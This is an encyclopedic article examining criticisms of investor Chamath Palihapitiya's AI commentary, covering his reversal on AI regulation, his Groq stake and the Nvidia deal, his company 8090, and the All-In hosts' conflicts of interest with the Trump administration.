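# Criticisms of Chamath Palihapitiya's AI Commentary and Conflicts of Interest

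## Palihapitiya's views on AI regulation and the charge against him

Chamath Palihapitiya is a technology investor and podcast host who runs Social Capital, a venture capital firm he started after working as an executive at Facebook. He hosts All-In, a weekly show about technology, markets and politics, with Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. He also heads 8090, a start-up that sells AI software to large companies. Axios, which interviewed him in June 2026, judged that his opinions carry weight in the White House and with hundreds of thousands of listeners.

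Critics accuse Palihapitiya of talking his book on AI, a finance phrase for publicly arguing for views that would raise the value of what one owns. He was an early backer of the AI chip company Groq, and both a chip maker and a seller of AI software could gain if AI models became cheap and plentiful. Talking one's book is a stronger accusation than having a conflict of interest. A person has a conflict of interest whenever a private stake could influence their judgement or advice, so someone can have one and still give honest advice.

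Palihapitiya himself makes a similar accusation against the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He accuses them of regulatory capture, which means bending rules or regulators to serve the firms they are supposed to govern. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) describes Sacks's version of the charge against Anthropic, in which a lab plays on fear of AI until the government passes strict rules that only the lab can easily meet, forcing start-ups and open-weight models out of the competition. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Palihapitiya and his co-hosts usually call them "open source", though many come without the data and code that produced them.

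### An FDA for AI

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Palihapitiya wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI. In a widely read Twitter post, he said that new drugs, aircraft and securities all need approval from a government body, and that AI would too. That April, in the All-In podcast episode *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update*, he argued for an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and Sacks opposed him.

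Under Palihapitiya's proposal, developers could build whatever they liked in private, as a chemist can. But before a model or an autonomous agent ran on the open internet, the companies that rent out computing power would have to run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, while trained specialists watched what it tried to do. Palihapitiya had run Facebook's platform for outside developers, which vetted their code similarly, and he thought a review might take weeks. He saw the alternative as a brittle law or an old statute stretched to cover something new, and the Supreme Court would have to sort out the result.

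Sacks replied that nobody yet knew what standard to test against, that approvals would go to the politically connected, and that other countries would not wait. Friedberg added that software can run anywhere. Palihapitiya acknowledged that review would cause some friction for small developers, but he thought the worst outcomes were bad enough to justify slowing some people down.

On 25 April 2023 the technology news site The Information published Palihapitiya's opinion piece *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and argued that expert oversight helps an industry grow as well as keeping people safe. Two days later the start-up founder Robert Lindsay replied on the same site that the federal government moves too slowly to keep up with AI. Both men then joined The Information's subscriber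 panel on the need for AI regulation.

All-In returned to the subject on 19 May 2023, in *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just asked the Senate for an agency that would license the training of AI models. Sacks called this regulatory capture, while Palihapitiya supported thoughtful oversight. So by then Palihapitiya had heard his co-host make the capture argument about one of the labs he now criticises, and had not been persuaded.

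The argument was already popular in his circle. At the All-In Summit that September, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley got the audience to shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*.

### The case for open source in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Palihapitiya was making the incumbent argument himself. The Next Web's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026) reported that in June he complained that Meta had wasted its chance to become the leading American open-weight lab, leaving a market split between closed American labs and cheaper Chinese open-weight ones. On 18 July he wrote on X that "the future is open source" and that it was time to accept this and move ahead. According to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Warns AI Restrictions Could Leave America at an Economic* (2026), his reasons were that limits on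 open models would weaken the American economy and create strategic risks.

The immediate cause was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American systems. US officials considered banning American firms from using Chinese open models. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training K3 on the answers.

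Palihapitiya gave his fullest answer on 24 July, on All-In's *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout, NYC Socialists* (2026), and repeated most of it in his newsletter that week, *Google’s biggest quarter ever*. He called the distillation complaint a red herring. He said a lab that wanted to stop distillation could check its customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, and tie each account to a payment card with a spending limit. He argued that the labs don't do this because it would slow their revenue. He also said that everyone has distilled from everyone, and that rivals now match a new model within weeks. He concluded that the labs were trying to protect their valuations, and that lasting profits would go to the applications built on models and to the chips and cloud services that models run on.

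On the podcast he also predicted that if Washington barred open models, a company like Coca-Cola would have to buy AI from two suppliers at 50 to 100 times the price its foreign competitors paid, and that the stock market would fall. He called this "not debatable".

Palihapitiya's argument is quite debatable, starting with the numbers. Calacanis opened the same episode by putting Kimi K3 at about half the price of comparable American models. Palihapitiya first said the closed labs charge 25 to 50 times the price of the open alternative, then doubled that for Coca-Cola. Some smaller open models may well be that much cheaper, but his argument needs one model that is both nearly free and as good as the frontier models, and half price is not nearly free. He also thinks the labs want a ban to protect their valuations, yet he thinks a ban would make those valuations collapse because investors would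 see that the revenue depended on a government favour. Both can be true only if the labs have misjudged their own interests.

His warnings became broader after that. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported an All-In discussion from 21 August in which he said restrictive rules would make foreign direct investment in the United States "go off of a cliff", and compared the effect to China's crackdown on its technology companies. On 12 September he quoted a line by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the need to slow AI models' improvement. He wrote that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source" and to concentrate power with Anthropic. The quoted line, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduces, contains nothing about open source.

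In his July essay, Palihapitiya did not mention the agency he had asked for in 2023 or explain why he no longer wanted it. The two positions differ more in tone than in logic, since someone could consistently oppose banning a whole category of model and still want each model reviewed before its public release. He also kept something like one of his earlier controls. In the June interview he suggested that AI companies should sometimes know who their users are and what they are typing, and the identity checks in his July essay apply the same idea to distillation. However, he presents these checks as something the labs could do themselves, without a regulator.

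The September post is harder to reconcile with his position in 2023, when he thought the dangers of AI were serious enough to justify slowing some developers down. Three years later, with far more capable models in use, he treated a call to slow down as a bid for power.

### The replies on substance

Amodei had already answered the accusation about open models. In a statement of 27 July, Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the risks that worry him, because those likely to misuse AI are mostly not legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. He wants a halt to sales of powerful chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and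 mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Palihapitiya's claim that the labs "are asking Washington to ban the competition" therefore looks weak, at least as applied to Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that closed labs stand to benefit from scrutiny of such models, but these warnings fall short of a request for a ban. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, even signed the industry's open letter in defence of open weights, which 235 companies backed, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Palihapitiya's September post came almost seven weeks after Amodei's denial and did not address it.

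A narrower version of the worry remains despite the denial. Amodei writes that guardrails on open-weight models are very difficult to apply and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. If a mandatory test required safeguards that users could not remove, or a way to recall a faulty model, a powerful open model might be unable to pass. The effect would be close to a ban, even if nobody had proposed one. Sacks made this argument on the August episode, when he called voluntary safety standards a Trojan horse. It is a better argument than the one about motives, but it depends entirely on how the tests are written. It also conflicts somewhat with what Palihapitiya asked for in April 2023, which was roughly expert testing before release.

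Palihapitiya is partly right about distillation, since the labs sell the access and could do more to find out who is buying it. His claim that identity checks would kill the account farms "overnight" is much weaker. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access to avoid detection, and an operation like that could presumably find people with genuine documents. A reader who commented under the essay also pointed out that the labs sell much of their service through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, where the cloud company knows the customer but the lab does not. The same reader corrected his statement that Anthropic had paid a $1.5 billion "fine" for training on publishers' work. The money was a settlement over pirated copies, and the court had found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. This distinction matters because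 the argument that "everyone has distilled from everyone" works only if buying books, pirating books and evading a competitor's access controls are all the same act.

According to Kahn, Amodei answers the general charge of capture by saying that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training spend, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn himself thinks regulated industries still compete. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must follow a great many rules. He admits that big chains probably find compliance easier than family businesses do, so the capture argument has some force, but it doesn't show that the public would be better off without the rules.

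Zvi Mowshowitz is more impatient in *AI #179 Part 2*, his newsletter from the end of July 2026. He discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would turn state requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports into federal law. The first analysis he saw concluded that the bill would not kill open source, but condemned it because a regulator could later move the thresholds. Mowshowitz complains that opponents will describe a bill as an attempt to kill open source even if, in practice, it places no restrictions on open models and expensive ones on the closed labs. He argues that no bill could let anyone publish any open model forever, as these opponents demand, and also deal with catastrophic risks. He acknowledged that he had not yet read the whole bill. He is also not entirely fair to the worry about thresholds, since agencies do reinterpret their powers.

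Mowshowitz answers several defenders of open models by name, including Sacks, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, but not Palihapitiya. His broader argument is still relevant to Palihapitiya's September post. He points out that proposals to slow frontier AI development would burden the leading companies, including Anthropic. Anyone who sees such a proposal as a grab for advantage needs to explain how those companies would benefit. One possible explanation is that a slowdown would preserve their lead, but Palihapitiya's post did not offer it.

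### Having a stake and being wrong

Critics of Palihapitiya often merge three claims: that he has a stake, that the stake shapes his view, and that the view is wrong. Investment records and his own statements can establish whether he has a stake, but not whether he is wrong, because his arguments would be just as strong or weak coming from someone with no investments. Whether identity checks would have stopped Moonshot depends on how Moonshot got in, and whether a ban would raise Coca-Cola's costs depends on prices.

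A financial stake in a view does not make the view wrong. Anthropic would profit from limits on open models, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them. If a stake were enough to refute a view, the government would be wrong both to restrict those models and to leave them unrestricted, yet one of those choices must be right. Palihapitiya's own case against the labs has the same weakness, because Anthropic's interest in protecting its valuation does not show that distillation is harmless.

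A speaker's financial stake matters more when the audience has to take his word for something. On the July episode, Calacanis asked Palihapitiya what corporate customers were telling him on 8090's sales calls. Listeners can't check his answer, so it makes sense to discount what he reports about demand for his own product. His public claims about prices or court rulings also need checking, but once someone has checked them, his motives no longer matter.

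The claim that Palihapitiya's financial stake shapes his views is the hardest to prove, and the dates offer evidence for and against it. He already had money in Groq when he asked for an FDA for AI, so that investment did not stop him from calling for rules that much of his industry disliked. By 2026 he was also running an AI software company and saying that the profits would go to applications and infrastructure, where his own money was. This is consistent with arguing for whatever he owns, but also with investing in what he believes, which is a venture capitalist's job.

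## Groq, 8090 and his predictions about chips and models

Palihapitiya's best-known AI investment is Groq, a company in San Jose, California, that designs chips for inference (running a trained AI model to produce answers). *Nvidia’s Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip-building are still* (Goldman, 2025) describes inference as the moment when AI stops being a sunk cost and starts to bring in revenue. Companies therefore want it to be fast and cheap.

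Most AI runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, which are Nvidia's main product. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters from separate memory chips, which causes much of the delay. Groq's designers instead stored the parameters on the processors themselves, and linked large numbers of these small processors with software that schedules their work in advance. This design produces answers very quickly, but a large model needs many chips.

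Groq also needs models it can run for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models secret and decide whose machines those models run on, so Groq can't offer them without the labs' agreement. Groq doesn't need permission to run open-weight models, and it rents out access to several of them. When these models improve, more customers have a reason to use Groq, and when the model is free, customers have more of their budget left for hardware. A ban on open-weight models would directly hurt a company like Groq.

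### The Groq stake and the Nvidia deal

According to Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Looks Set To Make A Windfall* (2025), Social Capital invested $10 million in Groq in 2017 and $52.3 million in 2018, for close to a third of the company. Palihapitiya sat on the board until 2021. BetaKit's *Groq’s staggering Nvidia deal has strong Canadian connections* gives $10 million as the total for the 2017 round, which Social Capital led and others joined, so Social Capital may have invested a little less than that in 2017. Its stake shrank as Groq later sold new shares to many other investors, and the stake's final size is not public.

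On 24 December 2025 Nvidia and Groq announced a licence-and-hire deal. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip designs and hired its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and about 90% of its staff, but did not buy Groq's shares. Groq continued as a separate company under its former finance chief.

Axios' *Nvidia deal a big win for Groq employees and investors* reported that most Groq shareholders would still receive a distribution for each share, at a price that valued the company at $20 billion. About 85% was to be paid up front, another 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year. Three months before the deal, investors had valued Groq at just under $7 billion.

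At $20 billion, each 1% of Groq was worth roughly $200 million. A third would have brought in about $6.7 billion, but dilution rules that out. Founders Crowd, a newsletter, estimates the stake at more than $4 billion without giving a source. For that to be right, Social Capital would have to have kept about a fifth of the company, which is possible but only a guess.

It is also unclear how much of the money is Palihapitiya's. Benzinga reasoned that he would keep most of it because Social Capital is now mainly his family office. But the firm made that change only in 2018, after its first Groq investment. Newcomer reported in *'The Dictator'* (2024) that Social Capital's first three funds had outside backers and that the firm takes a share of the funds' profits. If the Groq shares were held in those funds, much of the payout belongs to other people.

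Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and then hired some of its staff, which on paper looks like ordinary business rather than a merger. Companies must report large mergers to regulators, who can try to block them. In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They argued that the licence would be worth much less to other companies now that the people who improve the technology work for Nvidia. They also noted that the deal ended Groq's talks with OpenAI, which had been considering its chips.

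The Justice Department had already begun its own inquiry, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which relayed a New York Times story from September. Investigators want to know whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* objected that this defends the deal's result without answering the question about its structure. According to the article, fines are possible but an order to undo the deal is unlikely. Reuters put the price at $17 billion, which The Next Web could not reconcile with the $20 billion in earlier reports.

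The senators did not accuse Palihapitiya of shaping the deal, and he had left Groq's board four years earlier. But public descriptions linked to him loosely call the deal an acquisition, and whether it was one matters a great deal to Nvidia. ITU's *Commissioner — Chamath Palihapitiya*, his biography on the site of the United Nations agency's AI commission, lists Groq as "acquired by NVIDIA". The show notes for All-In's *Jensen Huang LIVE* list "Acquiring Groq" as part of the first topic.

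In March 2024, Social Capital dismissed two partners, Jay Zaveri and Ravi Tanuku. *One-time 'SPAC king' Chamath Palihapitiya just fired 2 partners* (Gurman, Tan and Chapman, 2024) reported that the dismissals followed an internal probe into an undisclosed matter involving Groq. The official reason, according to Axios' *Chamath Palihapitiya fires two Social Capital partners over AI investment*, was that they had set up a separate vehicle to invest in Groq without Palihapitiya's knowledge. Zaveri said the firm's leadership had approved the investment and taken part in it, and Tanuku's spokesperson said several employees had invested. Some former employees told Newcomer that the vehicle was a pretext for denying staff their share of profits. Palihapitiya did not answer Newcomer's questions.

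### What he told listeners about Groq

Palihapitiya promoted Groq heavily in early 2024. His *Quick Essays* on Social Capital's research site include a conversation with Ross from 5 February. He explained the chip at length on the All-In episode of 23 February, and according to a machine-generated summary from TubeGraph, the discussion presented it as faster and cheaper for inference than anything Nvidia had. The first topic listed for the following week's show was a "Groq update" (All-In, 2024). He interviewed Ross on stage that spring, and in March 2025 his site ran another piece on Groq and the chip race.

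He did not hide his interest. He was described in the February discussion as Groq's seed investor, and the website that carried the written pieces had Social Capital's name at the top. But knowing about his stake did not help listeners check claims such as the arrival of 3,000 customers within days.

To show that Groq had been a serious rival, the senators' letter quotes an unnamed Groq investor who said in February 2024 that customers were finding the chips "meaningfully, meaningfully faster and cheaper than any NVIDIA solution". The investor was almost certainly Palihapitiya, since the date and wording match the podcast. If so, the letter used a shareholder's sales pitch as evidence against the deal that paid him. Nvidia's willingness to spend billions on the technology does suggest that the pitch had some merit.

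The forecasts for Groq itself were less reliable. Longport (2024) reported a prediction from the stage interview that Groq would deploy 1.5 million chips within one to two years and might then supply half of the world's inference computing. According to BetaKit, Groq was aiming for only $500 million in revenue in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with supplying half of that market. Palihapitiya's original investment memo looked further ahead and suggested that Groq could be worth $100 billion by 2045. He reposted it on the day of the deal and added the word "Possibly". Groq reached a fifth of that value in nine years, an excellent return, but it has since lost its founder and most of its staff and has been raising $650 million to rebuild.

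### Did open models crush the value of models?

Palihapitiya also made his most important prediction about the AI market in February 2024, when he said on All-In that open-source models would "basically crush the value of models to zero economically". All-In Predictions (2025), an automated site that scores the hosts' forecasts, reproduces the passage. He expected the profits to go to owners of proprietary data and to sellers of "picks and shovels", the equipment everyone in a gold rush has to buy. Groq was one of those sellers. He added that this refined his view from a year earlier, so he already held some version of it when he was asking for an FDA for AI.

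The half of the prediction about equipment has come true. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $96.2 billion in 2026, 106% more than a year before, according to Summify, another site that publishes machine-generated summaries. The evidence for the half about data is weaker. All-In Predictions pointed to companies such as Thomson Reuters that sell AI products built on their own archives, but these companies earn far less from AI than the chip makers and the leading labs.

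His prediction about models has gone badly so far. All-In Predictions called it "inconclusive" in November 2025 because he had given no date, but that looks generous. By the site's own figures, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10 billion by mid-2025, and Anthropic's valuation rose from around $60 billion to around $180 billion that year. OpenAI has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and data centres, which gives Palihapitiya some support because it shows a model company's money going to the owners of hardware. But customers have paid OpenAI billions for its models, so they evidently don't think models are worthless.

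Open models accounted for about 20% of usage but only 4% of what customers spent on models, according to one study that All-In Predictions cites. Palihapitiya was right that it is hard to charge much for an open model, but he was wrong, at least over these two and a half years, that this would push the price of closed models to zero.

By August 2026 he was making a more modest argument. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026), he wrote that the newest models were also the most expensive, and that labs might take a long time to earn back their cost if customers did not want them. He was commenting on a chart in which Fable, Anthropic's top model, brought in 11% of the company's revenue. His worry about training costs is fair, but the other 89% came from Anthropic's other models, and customers who chose those had not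 left for an open alternative. Asianet Newsable (2026) had reported in June that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 after the government flagged security risks, which may have reduced the model's share.

*The Copium Wars*, published that summer in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, took the opposite view, saying the labs "will be fine" despite the Chinese models. It also argued that the United States should make room for open American models. So a person can support open models, as Palihapitiya does, without expecting them to ruin OpenAI and Anthropic.

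### 8090 as a buyer of AI

Palihapitiya started 8090 in January 2024. According to the article on him in Kris Yotam's wiki, the company originally promised to rebuild business software with 80% of the features at 90% less cost, using AI tools and engineers abroad. It now sells what it calls a Software Factory, a shared workspace where people and AI agents design, write, test and maintain a customer's software. Dina (2026), in *Chamath’s AI coding startup 8090 raises $135M*, describes the main selling point as control, since managers get an audit trail from the first idea to the finished program.

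8090 raised $135 million in June 2026, when Palihapitiya also became its full-time chief executive. In *Why we raised our Series A*, Palihapitiya (2026) said the money would go to hiring and computing power. The investors include Craft Ventures, The Production Board and LAUNCH, the firms of his All-In co-hosts Sacks, Friedberg and Calacanis. When the four discuss AI prices on the podcast, each has a link to 8090, which buys AI.

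Palihapitiya's July warning about Coca-Cola's AI costs also applies to 8090, an American company that has to pay for AI models. If good open models are available, 8090 can switch to them or use them to bargain with the closed labs. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools, so they are 8090's competitors as well as possible suppliers. 8090 therefore gives Palihapitiya a clearer interest in the 2026 argument than Groq does. Calacanis asked him about 8090's sales calls on the same episode, so attentive listeners knew he ran the company, but a general mention of a business doesn't disclose that the policy under discussion would affect its costs.

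Some facts about 8090 complicate the conflict-of-interest criticism. Its customers include the US government and companies in heavily regulated industries such as healthcare, aerospace and finance. These buyers may refuse Chinese models whether or not Washington bans them. Stricter rules on AI could also help 8090, because its product is an audit trail. Salesforce, which led the June round, has a major investment in Anthropic, according to Summify, so 8090's lead investor would stand to lose if the value of models fell to zero.

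Few named critics have argued in detail that Palihapitiya uses his AI commentary to promote his own investments. Newcomer, one of his harshest critics, writes about his deals and his treatment of colleagues. The Next Web (2026) came closer, observing that because he runs 8090, his bets on AI "are his own, not only commentary", but it did not accuse him of anything. Palihapitiya has not replied directly to the charge in these exchanges. Critics could, however, use an odd remark in his funding announcement, where he wrote that he had spent his career allocating different kinds of capital, including "reputational capital (ie explaining idea A vs idea B)", and that it was time to bring them all together. He may only have meant that running a company uses everything he has learned, but he was describing his public explanations as something he invests.

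### Do his views follow his money?

The timing of Palihapitiya's statements is evidence that Groq did not determine his views on regulation. He asked for a federal AI agency in 2023, six years after his first investment, when he owned a large piece of Groq and had a financial reason to oppose regulation. His fiercest attacks on the labs came in the summer of 2026, when he had less at stake because most of the Nvidia money was already due.

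The 2023 half of this test is weaker than it looks. Groq had almost no customers until early 2024, according to TubeGraph's account of the February episode, so it would have lost few sales in 2023 to a slow approval process for AI models. Palihapitiya already had a stake in Groq, but its business did not yet depend on a supply of good open models.

The payments still due in 2026 don't explain much either. Their size depended on the $20 billion valuation, which nothing he said about open models could raise. They gave him a reason to care about the Justice Department's inquiry, but that is separate from open models. A remaining stake in Groq would matter more, because a ban would hurt a company that rents out open models. Nvidia did not buy the shares, so Groq's old investors may still own part of what is left. It is not publicly known whether Social Capital kept a stake, but any stake it kept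 is probably worth far less than the payout.

His tone towards Nvidia has tracked his financial interests more closely. In February 2024 he was promoting Groq as the better and cheaper choice. In June 2026, six months after the deal, he told Axios (2026) that Nvidia and Huang had understood the moment for open-weight AI better than Meta had. The change may be innocent, since by then Nvidia had announced a processor built with the Groq technology he had always praised, but a critic can still fairly point it out.

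The timing of his shift on regulation matches his role at 8090 better than his ties to Groq. He had no AI software company when he called for a regulatory agency in 2023, and he became 8090's full-time chief executive less than a month before he attacked the labs in July 2026. But Kimi K3 and the talk of banning Chinese models also arrived that July, so even someone with no investments would have had a reason to speak up about open models then. More capable open models and three more years of watching Washington could also have changed his mind about regulation, though he has not said that they did.

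Even a sincere investor's holdings and opinions will usually match. Palihapitiya argued in a 2016 memo for a new computing stack that would let machine learning power most software, years before he had a podcast on which to promote it. Forecasts that go against his holdings are therefore more informative, and he has made at least one. According to All-In Predictions, he said that AI hardware designs would follow models in becoming open, because customers want simple designs they can plug in. That would hurt a company that depends on a proprietary chip. In June 2026 he also said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would gain from public distrust of the labs, and none of the three is among the notable investments in his official biography.

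The amount 8090 spends on open and closed AI models would be better evidence. If 8090 runs mostly on Claude and GPT and passes the cost on to its customers, a ban on open models would barely affect it. If its profit margin depends on cheap open models, Palihapitiya was arguing in July for access to models his own company needs. He could publish those figures, along with Social Capital's remaining share of Groq.

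## The All-In hosts' ties to the Trump administration

Two of the three co-hosts whose firms invested in 8090 also advise President Trump. Sacks was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's science council, of which Friedberg is a member. The charge against Sacks concerns a public office, but Palihapitiya has no job in the administration, so the charge against him is about access and shared interests.

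### From the fundraiser to the science council

In June 2024, Sacks and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco. The local news site SFist (2025) reported that it raised $12 million, and Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* reports that dinner cost $500,000 a couple. That December, after winning the election, Trump named Sacks his AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for an adviser who steers policy across departments. According to Fortune (2024), Trump said Sacks would also lead his council of science and technology advisers.

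Sacks took the job on condition that he could keep working at Craft Ventures, his investment firm. The White House made him a special government employee, a temporary adviser who may keep outside work but has to follow ethics rules. The post was unpaid and limited to 130 days' work. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Top Tech Goon Uses White House Gig to Promote His Podcast*, which relays a Semafor report, Sacks tracked his working days carefully so he could spread them out. He stayed until March 2026.

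Sacks seems to have kept most of his influence after leaving the White House. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials enough that they considered reviewing frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that a 90-day review could slow American labs while China raced ahead, and Trump weakened the plan.

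Friedberg sits on the council with the investor Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calacanis is the political outlier among the hosts. He often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation, though Basu notes that he mostly agrees with the others about AI.

Palihapitiya's own official seat is on the AI for Good Global Commission, an international body set up by the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU). According to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*, the commission first met at the agency's 2026 summit, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of Salesforce, Marc Benioff. The commission's *About Us* page describes its job as identifying practical ways to strengthen trust in AI and spread its benefits. The seat shows that Palihapitiya has standing in AI policy, but it has nothing to do with Trump. It adds another business link, because Salesforce had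 just led 8090's funding round, though ITU's biography of Palihapitiya does name 8090.

### What the Times reported about Sacks

On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*. Five reporters had worked on it for months, using Sacks's financial disclosures, other documents and interviews. They counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. They wrote that many of those companies could benefit from policies he supported.

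The Times also counted 438 investments in companies that the disclosures class as software or hardware, though the companies promote themselves as AI businesses or have AI in their names. Gizmodo adds these to the 449, but that can't be right, because the total would be 887 and there were only 708 investments in all. Most of the 438 are presumably among the 449. If so, whether Sacks sold his AI holdings depends largely on what counts as an AI company. Gizmodo says nearly every technology start-up has turned itself into one over the past two years.

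The number of holdings is also a poor measure of how much money was at stake. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* quotes the Times's caveat that the filings omit the value of Sacks's remaining AI and crypto stakes and the dates on which he sold others. The reporters acknowledged that this made it hard to tell whether he had profited from government service. A venture firm typically owns small pieces of many companies, most of which never become very valuable, so 449 holdings could be worth a great deal or fairly little.

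One case from the investigation involves Anduril, a defence company in which Craft Ventures has a stake. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped to write, encouraged the Pentagon to buy from American AI companies. In September 2025 Anduril announced a $159 million Pentagon award to design prototypes of a headset that combines night vision with AI. Anduril replied that its founder was the best designer of such headsets in the world, and that its talks with the Army had begun before the plan came out.

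If the talks did come first, the plan probably didn't cause the award. Sacks still had a conflict of interest, because he was advising on military use of AI while his firm owned part of a likely supplier.

### The ethics waivers

Curi (2026) explains in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* that federal law bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters where they have a financial interest. The government can waive this rule for individuals, and it gave Sacks two waivers, one for AI and one for cryptocurrency.

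The advocacy group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign. In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, it blamed his designation as a special government employee for exempting him from anti-corruption laws. That is partly wrong, since special government employees are still subject to the main conflict rule. It was the waivers that allowed him to work on matters that affected his investments.

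Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, quotes Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, who called the waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. She said they lacked the objective analysis that would show a public benefit and that their breadth was highly unusual. She also said they were meant to let Sacks profit from his position, but that claim about motive needs more evidence than a badly argued waiver.

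Sacks responded on All-In that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*, his lawyers at Clare Locke wrote that he had filed the required disclosures and received both ethics letters after agency review. They also denied that he had worked on AI policy for a time without an AI letter.

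Sacks's two points seem inconsistent, because an adviser with no conflicts wouldn't need a waiver. Ethics officials may have decided that the remaining stakes were too small or too remote to matter, though Clark could fairly dispute that judgement. The waiver allowed Sacks to act but didn't remove his financial interest.

### Sacks's other replies and his defenders

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" on X and the Times a "hoax factory", and his spokeswoman told the paper that the "conflict of interest narrative is false". He said that whenever he disproved one accusation, the reporters moved on to another. His lawyers cited a supposed dinner between Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which they said never happened and which the Times had removed from its story. Protos' *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times* reports that the lawyers demanded that the paper abandon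 the article. The Times said it remained confident in its reporting.

Sacks's main defence on the money is that the job made him poorer. He sold stakes in companies including Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and told listeners that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a substantial cost to himself. This may well be true, as shares in AI companies have risen a great deal since. But selling some holdings doesn't remove his interest in the others, and outsiders can't work out whether he gained or lost overall without values and dates. His lawyers also complained that the Times had played down similar conflicts among Democratic advisers such as Anita Dunn and Huma Abedin. If so, the paper was unfair to Sacks, but that doesn't change his own holdings.

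The White House called Sacks an "invaluable asset" for Trump's aim of American technological dominance, and dozens of his friends in the industry defended him on X. Benioff wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". Fortune (2025) names OpenAI's Sam Altman among the prominent figures who reacted. Gizmodo mocked the defenders for arguing that an official in charge of new technologies should be heavily invested in them. A more serious version of their argument is that the government needs people who know the industry, and those people usually have a financial stake in it.

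However, the defenders' support is weak evidence that Sacks had no conflict, because many of them wanted the policies he was delivering. Less than two weeks after the article, Trump signed an order Sacks had championed, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Google, Andreessen's venture firm and OpenAI, which Sacks had once accused of regulatory capture, had all lobbied for the order.

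Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposed the order but told Michigan Public that conflicts of interest weren't his main objection. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he said, adding that he had seen no plan to reduce the risks of AI.

Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, relays a September report that White House officials had privately researched whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. The report shows that some of his colleagues were worried, but not what they found.

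### The July 2025 summit and the podcast's business

The Times's reporting on All-In bears more directly on Palihapitiya, because he is one of its hosts. In July 2025 Sacks presided over an AI summit in Washington where Trump spoke. Sacks had planned for All-In to host it. According to a proposal the Times obtained, sponsors were asked to pay $1 million each for a private reception and other perks at an event "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators". Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, insisted on a second host so that the event wouldn't look like a government endorsement of the podcast.

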